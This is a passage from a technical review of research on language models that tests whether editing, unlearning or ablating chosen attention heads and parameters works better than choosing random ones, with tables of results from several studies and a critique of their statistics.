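Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the spread of its outputs along that direction, and α is a strength the user chooses.

Wang and Veitch applied this to Alpaca-7B, selecting 16 of its 1,024 heads. They multiplied the model's truthfulness score by its informativeness score, so that a model couldn't do well by always declining to answer. They repeated the experiment on 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing θ for each head in the same way and trying a range of strengths. Editing the chosen heads gave significantly higher scores (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

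A rank test with only 16 random sets can't produce a p-value this small, so the value must depend on stronger assumptions. The real problem was the edit itself, and more random sets would not have exposed it.

### Finding a better edit

Wang and Veitch wanted to compare the best possible edit at each location. They turned the search into a training problem, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question. Their training objective, IPO, measures how far the edited model has shifted towards the truthful answer:

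*h* = log [ (*p*(truthful) / *p*₀(truthful)) / (*p*(untruthful) / *p*₀(untruthful)) ]

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability and *p* the edited model's. Training minimises the average of (*h* − 1/(2τ))². This moves *h* up to a target and no further, which limits damage to the rest of the model's behaviour. They tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the target is 1, which means multiplying the odds of the truthful answer over the untruthful one by about 2.7. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the odds rise about 148-fold.

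To confine the edit to certain heads, they used a small LoRA update of the form

new layer output = old layer output + (*a* · *o*) × *Wb*

The vector *o* joins the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, and the matrix *W* converts them into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. The vector *b* has one block of 128 numbers per head, and Wang and Veitch set every block to zero except those of the selected heads. Training finds *a* and *b*, and the product *a* · *o* is a single number that sets the edit's strength at each token.

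They first trained this update with no restriction on the heads, which gave an almost perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. They used this as their benchmark for full fine-tuning, though it changes only the attention output matrices. The optimised edit did about as well as the benchmark when confined to the 16 chosen heads, and often when confined to the same random sets of heads that had looked useless with the simple edit.

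Sixteen heads might give an optimiser too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. Edits at five of them matched the benchmark, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy. If 5 in 24 is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would also work, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 430. The other 19 heads did worse, so heads are not all interchangeable, but an edit can succeed at more than one of them.

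As Wang and Veitch describe it, the single-head edit is only partly local. It restricts *b*, which determines where the edit writes, but not *a*, which reads the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from a neighbouring head with an accurate probe. They mention that a constant could replace *a* · *o*, and repeating the experiment that way would show how much this matters. The comparison between chosen and random sets of 16 is still fair, because *a* was unrestricted in both.

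### How a weak edit creates a false location

The simple edit favoured the chosen heads because the choice of heads and the edit both depended on the same statistics. A probe is accurate when a head's outputs on true and false answers are well separated. The edit moves the head's output along the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that at a head with a poor probe, the estimated difference may be mostly noise.

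A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a head's output is 128 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher averages it over 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers. Chance alone would put the two averages about 0.5 apart. At a head where the real distance is 1.5, a probe could be right 77% of the time, and the estimated direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. At a head where the real distance is 0.1, a probe could be right only 52% of the time, and the cosine would be about 0.2, so the edit would push the output in a largely random direction.

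In that case the random arm has a bad edit as well as random heads, so its failure can't be attributed to the heads alone. As with learning rates in sparse fine-tuning, the remedy is to optimise the edit separately for each arm, with equal effort.

It also helps to compare an edit with the best result that training can achieve. The simple edit fell far short of that benchmark even at the chosen heads. When even the best edit in an experiment falls that far short, a gap between chosen and random locations may only show which locations suit the editing method.

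Weak edits can also produce misleading ties between locations. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports steering a model's reasoning at heads chosen because their activity separated two classes of examples. On 512 test problems, these heads had no consistent advantage over random heads. This extends the negative result beyond truthfulness, but steering didn't reliably improve the model's answers, so the tie is not good evidence that the locations are equivalent.

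### What the chosen heads may still be good for

The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, even with the optimised edit. Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, which may differ from what it writes when it answers freely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, though they don't consider their evidence for this rigorous. The probes were also trained on fixed true and false answers, so the advantage isn't surprising.

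The study also covered only one model and one concept. Its result refutes the general rule that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is stored, because one clear counterexample is enough, but it doesn't establish that chosen heads never beat random ones once the edit is good.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained a fixed vector to add to the output of each selected head, using 3% of the heads in Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. They compared random heads, heads with accurate probes, and heads chosen by their own method, which first trains a scaling factor for every head on the task and then keeps the heads with the largest factors. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models. MQuAKE tests reasoning from an altered fact, and CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

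| Task | Untrained model | Random heads | Heads with accurate probes | Heads with largest scaling factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 29.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

Across the three tasks, training random heads gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from the best selection method. Selecting heads by probe beat random selection on two tasks but did worse on CLUTRR, in all three models. On TruthfulQA, probe-selected heads beat random ones by between 1.5 points (Gemma-7B) and 10.5 points (Llama 2-7B). Yin and colleagues report one score for each random arm without the spread between draws, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

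Yin and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Wang and Veitch, since their TruthfulQA scores are also multiple-choice. The type of edit may also matter, because Yin and colleagues added the same vector at every token, whereas Wang and Veitch let the strength vary, and a more flexible edit should depend less on where it is applied. This explanation is only a guess, since the models and measures also differ. Selecting heads looks worthwhile for someone who wants to train only a few, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour is stored in them because, as in sparse fine-tuning, the selected heads may just be easier to train.

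### Edits that write something new

An optimised edit may be able to write truthfulness into a head that had nothing to do with it. A defender of localisation could therefore reasonably object that success at random heads does not show where the original model stored truthfulness. The objection applies equally to success at the chosen heads. If an edit can install a behaviour in a place that never held it, a successful edit does not show where the behaviour was stored.

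Edits to facts seem to leave the old fact in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three models with ROME and MEMIT, then searched for a single mask that would undo many edits by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. Masks covering 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. A mask trained on other facts can't supply these answers, so the information must have survived the edit. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers attend to at the expense of the original fact.

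This doesn't show that the original fact was in a different layer. ROME adds its change to the existing matrix, so the old association could still be there. But there is also evidence of old information elsewhere in edited models. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines edited models that return to the old answer under certain prompts, and finds later attention heads that still carry information about that answer. Switching these heads off made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely.

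Edits are hard to use as evidence of storage because a weak edit may fail at a location if the method doesn't suit it, and a strong one may succeed by adding something that wasn't there. A possible compromise is to optimise an edit that can only amplify or suppress what a head already produces, as the scaling factors in *LoFiT* do. If editing the chosen heads then works clearly better than editing random ones, the chosen heads probably carry something relevant to the behaviour, although they might only be passing on a signal from earlier layers.

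## Does unlearning work better when confined to the parameters that hold the knowledge?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge, such as a person's phone number or the text of a novel. Many methods first choose the parameters that seem to hold the knowledge and then update only those, to avoid damaging everything else. In the experiments with a fair random baseline, targeting the right parameters has made little difference to the model's answers after unlearning. It may make more difference to whether the knowledge can return, but nobody has yet run the comparison needed to test this.

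### Forget sets, retain sets and equal retained ability

An unlearning experiment uses a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains similar material it should keep. The ideal result is the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Retraining usually costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model.

The methods differ in what they train the model to do:

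- **Gradient ascent** lowers the probability of the old answers. A variant called WGA concentrates on the words the model is most sure of.
- **NPO** treats the old answers as examples to avoid, and pushes less hard once the model has moved well away from them. SimNPO is a simpler version.
- **DPO** also rewards a replacement such as "I don't know".
- **RMU** pushes the model's internal vectors for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction.
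- **Gradient difference** combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

These unlearning methods can all erase more if the experimenter accepts more damage to the model. Suppose one method erases 90% of the forget set and reduces the model's general ability by 10%, while another erases 70% and reduces it by 2%. These figures don't show which method is better, because a gentler run of the first might also have erased 70% with a 2% loss. A fair comparison measures how much each method erases at the same level of retained ability.

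Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, did this by blending each unlearned model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, producing a series of models from untouched to fully unlearned, and then calculated two scores. One is forget quality at the point where the model keeps 95% of its original utility. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of how far the model's answers differ from those of a model that never saw the forget set. It is negative in these experiments, and higher is better.

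The other score is the area under the curve that plots forgetting against retention for all the blends. It uses extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If the model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer, extraction strength is about 0.7.

### Training the layers that look up a fact

The best evidence that the choice of components matters comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024; published at ICML 2025). They studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and much of their data paired 1,567 athletes with the sports they play. They divided factual recall into a lookup stage, in which early layers add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn that information into an answer.

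To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the model's activity at each layer. In Gemma-7B, accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they trained the blocks of neurons in those layers. They compared this with training components chosen by their effect on the output, using causal tracing or a faster approximation called attribution patching, and with training random components with the same number of parameters.

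In one experiment, the researchers tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. They then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, which the unlearning had not used. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Components trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
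| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All blocks of neurons | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Retained ability is nearly equal across the rows, so the comparison between lookup and output-based components is fair in that respect. Testing only one wording can be misleading. Attribution patching seemed to erase the facts completely, yet the model could still recall three-quarters of them when the questions were worded differently.

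The random components are a poor baseline here because they had barely forgotten anything, even when tested in the original wording. Guo and colleagues trained them with settings tuned for causal tracing, and random subsets often need a different learning rate. Their random blocks of neurons are a better control because they used the settings tuned for the lookup layers. Training the lookup layers beat training these random blocks on multiple-choice questions in all four of the paper's editing tasks. But in the basketball experiment, training the whole model did nearly as well. Both results are below the 25% or so expected from a model that knew nothing and guessed among the four sports. This suggests that the models had learned to avoid answering "basketball", which is different from not knowing the answer.

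These results support the claim that the depth of the parameters matters more than they support the claim that a small set of parameters holds the knowledge. The lookup set for one task contained 1.13 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of a model this size, and the random blocks came from all depths.

### Relearning as a test

A model that gives no correct answers may still hold the knowledge and have learned not to express it. A relearning test checks for this by briefly retraining the model on part of the forget set and then asking about the rest. If the model can again state facts that were not in the retraining data, it probably still held them.

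Guo and colleagues applied this test after changing the recorded sports of 16 or 64 athletes. They retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited through causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the correct answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about a third, so the 20% is consistent with no recovery. However, Guo and colleagues describe editing random components, random blocks of neurons or the whole model as competitive with editing the lookup layers on this test. Output-based selection clearly did worst. It tends to select extraction components, which leaves the underlying fact available to any other route to the output.

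Probing gave similar results. After edits to the output-based components, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Probe accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup layers, though in Gemma-2-9B editing random blocks of neurons was again competitive.

Relearning only works as a test if the facts are independent. When Guo and colleagues edited models to treat every basketball player as a golfer and then retrained them on half of the players, the models regained 100% on the other half, whichever editing method was used. They could work out the rule without remembering any individual athlete. The retraining also has to be strong enough to recover something. On facts from CounterFact, a dataset of general factual statements, models regained no more than 7% with any method, so the test could hardly distinguish between the methods.

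### Random vectors against three localisation methods

Lee and colleagues compared unlearning confined to chosen parameters with unlearning confined to random ones, at equal retained ability. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with 10% as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on this material.

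They selected parameters by value vector, the row of weights that determines what one neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. They tested three ways of choosing the 10% of vectors most relevant to the forget set. "Activations" picks long vectors whose neurons fire strongly on the forget set. MemFlex picks vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE multiplies weights by gradients, as SNIP does, and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set. They then applied NPO to each selection and to three random selections of the same size.

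| Value vectors trained | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of three) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors had the best average on all four scores, though some of the gaps are small. WAGLE's area on Llama was only 0.004 below the random mean, and the random draws had a standard deviation of 0.005. Still, three methods designed to locate the knowledge should have beaten a random choice on at least one score.

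WAGLE and MemFlex were not designed for value vectors, so Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form, which selects the top 80% of individual weights. Randomly chosen weights still did slightly better, with an area of 0.536 against 0.532. This is a weak test of selection, since any two masks that large share most of their weights. Two other variations chose 5% of the vectors or replaced NPO with RMU. In both, WAGLE's area was 0.005 higher than the random average, but its forget quality was lower.

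A larger comparison found similar results. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, ranked ten ways of choosing parameters, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B with data derived from TOFU. Random selection came third under both NPO and SimNPO, ahead of WAGLE, MemFlex and a score designed to find where the model stores a fact.

Selecting which weights to update also made no difference in a study of image classifiers. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the class to be forgotten. They replaced its mask with a random one of equal size, or removed it, and kept everything else the same. In all three cases, the forgotten class was equally easy to recover from the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-10,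 a collection of small labelled photographs, recovery was about 52 percentage points higher than in a network retrained without the class.

Habbati and colleagues confirmed with an equivalence test that any differences were within a set margin. Their explanation is that about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the final layers before they applied any mask, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network.

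### Planting knowledge in a known place

These methods may have failed because they chose the wrong parameters. An experimenter can rule that out by putting the knowledge in known parameters and supplying their location to the unlearning method.

Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia built an early benchmark of this kind in 2024. They chose a share of the neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only those until the model had memorised certain passages, then checked whether localisation methods could find those neurons. A second benchmark removed the neurons each method picked to test the methods on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often damaged the model's memory of other passages too.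 Chang, Thomason and Jia did not use the passages they had planted in chosen neurons to compare unlearning methods.

Lee and colleagues did make that comparison, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on the retain set. At this stage the model had never seen the forget set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They erased the forget set by updating either the same 10%, which they called the oracle, or a different random 10%.

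They repeated this with five sets of random masks, two models and four objectives. The table gives the mean area for each combination. The last column gives a rough 95% range for the oracle's advantage, reconstructed from the published averages and the typical size of the gap within a seed.

| Model and objective | Random 10% | Oracle 10% | Range for the oracle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −0.021 to 0.035 |
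| Llama, NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −0.025 to 0.013 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −0.017 to 0.007 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −0.030 to 0.022 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | −0.017 to 0.009 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −0.010 to 0.012 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −0.007 to 0.021 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −0.004 to 0.008 |

The oracle did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in four. On forget quality, it did better in five of eight. Lee and colleagues report p-values above 0.3 for all 16 comparisons. They found a similar result on a second dataset of invented personal records, where the area was 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors over three seeds.

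This is surprising, because a perfect solution exists within the oracle's 10%. Restoring those vectors to their values from the end of step 1 would produce exactly the model that never saw the forget set, with a forget quality of about zero. The oracle actually scored between −8.6 and −14.3. Knowing the location would therefore be very useful to someone who had kept the old values, but training on the unlearning objectives did not recover them.

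Lee and colleagues suspected that their objectives gave too little guidance, since most of them depend only on the final answer. So they also trained the vectors to make the output of each layer's block of neurons match that of a model never trained on the forget set. Three random selections came about as close to this target as the oracle did.

### What five seeds could have missed

Lee and colleagues calculated the reported p-values by shuffling points along the trade-off curves. Those points are blends of the same few models, so the p-values don't measure whether the oracle would win with new random masks. That depends on the variation between seeds, and there are only five. Even if the oracle had won with all five, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 32.

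The ranges in the table are more informative. For WGA on Llama, an advantage of up to about 0.035 could have gone undetected with five seeds. That is nearly as large as the 0.038 gap between random vectors and the worst localisation method on the same model. For RMU on OLMo, only an advantage of up to about 0.008 could have gone undetected.

Across the eight comparisons, the oracle's average advantage is almost exactly zero. The comparisons share random seeds, so they are not fully independent, but even allowing for that, an average advantage above 0.02 is unlikely.

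Forget quality is noisier. For DPO on Llama, the range is about −2.3 to 1.6, so the data are compatible with an advantage larger than three of the six gaps between random and chosen vectors in the earlier experiment. One comparison, NPO on Llama, favours the oracle. Its forget quality was higher by 0.89 on average, and the published figures imply that it scored higher with nearly every seed. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.05, compared with the reported 0.31. But under NPO on OLMo, the random vectors scored higher almost as consistently, by 0.14 on average. With 16 comparisons, one or two results like these would be expected by chance.

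The experiment rules out a large, general advantage for the oracle on these scores, but there could still be a modest advantage for a particular model and objective. Results from 20 seeds would be a better basis for claiming one.

### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localised unlearning. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of ordinary text and details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random mask covering 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group updated only the weights in that group's mask, while ordinary text updated every weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

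Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the data reliably. A random 1% was enough in the reinforcement-learning experiments on mathematics, so learning new facts probably needs more capacity than improving a skill the model already has. At 5%, masking scattered weights rather than whole attention heads and neurons made no clear difference.

Boglioni and colleagues then measured whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the forget set. Their score is the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's masks shows more sign of change than a random weight outside them. A method that ignored location would score 0.5. They tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which derives from ROME. They also built an oracle that applies gradient difference only to the three masks holding the forget set, which together cover 15% of the eligible weights.

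On email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the other two methods 0.500 and the oracle 0.915. The results for other kinds of data and for the 7B model were almost the same. The oracle can't change any weight outside its masks, so its score is high by design. The score is below 1 probably because some weights inside the masks hardly moved.

The methods suppressed answers even when they missed the right weights. The table shows the percentage of words or word-pieces in the forget set's answers that the models still got right, so lower is better.

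| Type of data | 1B: MemFlex | 1B: SimNPO | 1B: oracle | 7B: MemFlex | 7B: SimNPO | 7B: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Phone number | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Birth city | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Driver's licence | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

AlphaEdit left between 14% and 65%. The oracle was clearly best only for email addresses in the 1B model, and it did worse than SimNPO on phone numbers in both models. MemFlex often equalled the oracle even though its changes were unrelated to where the data was, but it also made the model much less confident about the retain set.

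The oracle's main advantage was that the models kept more of their general ability. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Boglioni and colleagues therefore did not compare the two methods at equal retained ability, and their settings may explain part of the difference. In the 1B model, they gave SimNPO a weight of 3 for forgetting and 0.01 for retaining, and gave the oracle weights of 5 and 1.

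They also tested whether the data would resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on details of other invented people, then prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted how many people's details it revealed at least once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the fewest, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many, and SimNPO was in between.

SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods leaked the same people's driver's licence details, so some records may be harder to erase than others. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but their evidence is mostly from email addresses.

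### The two oracle experiments compared

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | Value vectors | Individual weights |
| Share of those units the oracle updates | 10% | 15%, in three masks |
| Where the model learned the retain set | All parameters | Three other masks |
| Unlearning objective | WGA, NPO, DPO or RMU | Gradient difference |
| Same objective on a random subset of equal size | Yes | None reported |
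| Forgetting in the model's answers | No better than random | Similar to the best other method for most types of data |
| Resistance to relearning | Not tested | Best for email addresses, tied for phone numbers and licences |

The experiment by Boglioni and colleagues lacks the most important comparison here, because they report no run of gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights or on the whole model. Their oracle differs from SimNPO in which weights it updates, how few it may change, its objective and its settings. Any of these differences could explain why the oracle did less damage and leaked less. For example, updating only 15% of the weights might protect the rest of the model regardless of which weights they are.

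The oracle's masks also reflected information about the retain set, since they contained none of the weights assigned to the people the model was supposed to remember. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the retain set was spread over all the parameters, so neither arm could avoid updating weights that held it. Two random baselines would separate the effect of avoiding the retain set's weights from the effect of updating the forget set's weights. Each would draw 15% of the weights, one from the whole eligible region and the other from outside both the forget and the retain masks. If the oracle beat the second baseline, the benefit would have to come from updating the weights that hold the forget set.

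The two results could both be right, because they mostly measure different things. When Lee and colleagues updated random vectors, the vectors that had learned the forget set did not change. The model gave fewer of the old answers because changes to other vectors suppressed them. As with edits at random places, this shows that the updated vectors can control the answers, but not that they store them. A relearning attack might easily undo the suppression in these models and fail on the oracle models. But the oracle might also only suppress the answers, since it never got close to the original values. Running the relearning test on both sets of models would show which is true.

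### When the storage place is not the best place to update

The location of a fact could still be a poor guide to which parameters to update to erase it. Qian and colleagues tested this by adding invented facts to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, either through its own weights or through added LoRA matrices. Their localisation score distinguished the two routes with an accuracy of 0.981, where chance is 0.5. They then tried to erase each of 36 facts through each route, with the same objective and about the same number of trainable parameters.

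Intervening on the LoRA parameters worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, while intervening where the fact was stored worked better for only 17. If half of the facts were stored in LoRA and half in the model's own weights, as the paired design suggests, then LoRA worked better for every fact stored in the model's own weights. The LoRA parameters were easier to train, and that outweighed the effect of location. The experiment shows that where a fact is stored can be a bad guide to where to intervene when the options differ in other ways. It is weaker evidence about two subsets of the same kind of parameter, which Lee and colleagues compared.

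Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the predicted effect of the unlearning update. For each group of weights, they estimate how much one small step would help forgetting, then subtract the predicted damage to other abilities. The best choice depends on the unlearning objective, as groups chosen for NPO and for SimNPO on the same data had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.14.

Their rankings on the LACUNA models are the best evidence in this work that selection can help. Random selection came ninth of ten under NPO and last under SimNPO. But these gains can't come from finding the stored data, because the method selects whole columns of weight matrices. The LACUNA masks consist of individual weights scattered at random, so every column contains about the same share of the forget set's weights. The better columns must have been easier or safer to train for some other reason.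 On the TOFU data, their full method beat random selection by only 0.005 to 0.007, but beat WAGLE by 0.14 to 0.30.

The best subset might also change as unlearning proceeds. Qian and colleagues' method could swap up to 10% of the selected groups for others after 160 of 200 steps. Under gradient difference on the LACUNA models, this improved six of twelve runs and left the other six unchanged. No run could score worse, because the method tries each option to the end, including no change, and keeps the one with the best final score. The median improvement was 0.0025 on scores of around 100, so revising the subset late in training seems to matter very little.

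### Models built with a known storage place

Developers could avoid the search by deciding where knowledge goes before training starts. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, masks the gradient so that chosen text updates only a chosen part of the network, which developers can later delete. Boglioni and colleagues used the same idea to plant the personal data they studied.

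*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) identifies two drawbacks of strict separation. Each source of data needs its own parameters, which becomes impractical with millions of sources, and the model can't combine what it learns from different sources. The paper's design, NULLs, has shared neurons that are active for all text and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source activates a small random selection of the sink neurons.

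The model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article activated 100 of the sinks, so two articles shared only one or two sinks per layer on average. Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates interfere with learning a fact that appears in only one article. That article's sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct.

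To unlearn an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and activated those of the most similar article. The model lost most of the facts that appeared only in the original article and kept those that other articles also mentioned. The result was close to a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged knowledge from related articles about as fast as they removed knowledge of the target article.

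They also tested whether retraining could restore a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books after unlearning. Fewer than ten steps of retraining reversed ordinary gradient-based unlearning, but retraining did not reverse unlearning done by switching off the sinks.

The sinks for each article were chosen at random, and nothing distinguished them before training. Training made them the place where the model stored the article, so a randomly chosen subset can be a real storage site.

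## What does it show when removing chosen parts hurts a capability and removing random ones does not?

It shows that the chosen parts matter more to the task than typical parts do. This is an easy test to pass, because most parts of a large model matter little to any one task. A chosen set can pass just by including something that every task needs.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found parts of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Removing either of two heads in the second layer took away nearly all of the model's mathematical ability. A random set of five heads has about a 1% chance of including one of the two, so removing a "mathematics set" that included one would hurt mathematics more than removing about 99% of random sets. But the set would not be specific to mathematics, because removing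 either head also took away most or all of the model's ability to write code.

The 90 neurons that Ji and colleagues switched off are a more extreme case, because every kind of task depends on them. Yet on any single benchmark, switching them off would hurt performance far more than switching off random neurons.

Removing random parts can also hurt one capability much more than another. When Ji and colleagues switched off 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed at about 82%. Mathematics may be easier to disrupt than multiple-choice questions, because one error can spoil a long calculation. A loss confined to mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the removed parts were specific to mathematics.

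### Finding heads by removing groups

Testing each of 1,024 heads alone takes 1,024 evaluations of the model. Repeating the whole search after each pick takes 5,120 for a set of five. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. They used compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero:

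1. Draw 100 random groups of about 20 heads, with each head in roughly the same number of groups.
2. Set the heads in one group to zero, measure accuracy on 100 questions, and repeat for every group.
3. Estimate the effect of each head from the 100 accuracies.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative effects.

The third step finds the effects *x* that minimise

(1/2*M*) ‖*y* − (*β*₀ + Φ*x*)‖² + λ‖*x*‖₁

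*M* is the number of groups, *y* lists the measured accuracies and *β*₀ is the accuracy with nothing removed. Each row of Φ represents one group, with ones marking the heads in it. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 measurements, many solutions would fit equally well without the last term. That term, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute effects, favours solutions in which most effects are zero.

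The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. It could miss a pair of redundant heads, where removing both destroys the skill although removing just one has no effect. With 100 groups of 20 heads, any particular pair has only about a 4% chance of appearing together in at least one group.

### What the model lost

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing five heads. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. The general score averages four benchmarks, including MMLU.

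| Model | Mathematics heads: GSM8K | Mathematics heads: general | Code heads: MBPP | Code heads: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

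Bair and colleagues conclude that several skills depend on a few specialised heads. They don't claim that those heads are sufficient, because models that kept only a task's heads performed poorly.

They ran several controls, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and changed MBPP by about one point. They seem to have used only three random draws, but a gap of 35 points on GSM8K is unlikely to be luck. They report no random-head control for the Qwen models, which had the largest losses. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with average values did almost as much damage (36.3 points) as replacing them with zeros.

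They also excluded "universal" heads, which turned up for several tasks, from their lists. This removes the most obvious cases of generally important heads, but the general score may not reveal the others. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing a single universal head lowered mathematics by 19.7 points and code by 44.5, while the general score fell by only 1.9. The four general benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can miss damage to the model's ability to write longer answers. The average can also hide a large loss on one benchmark. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, from 80.4% to 71.3%.

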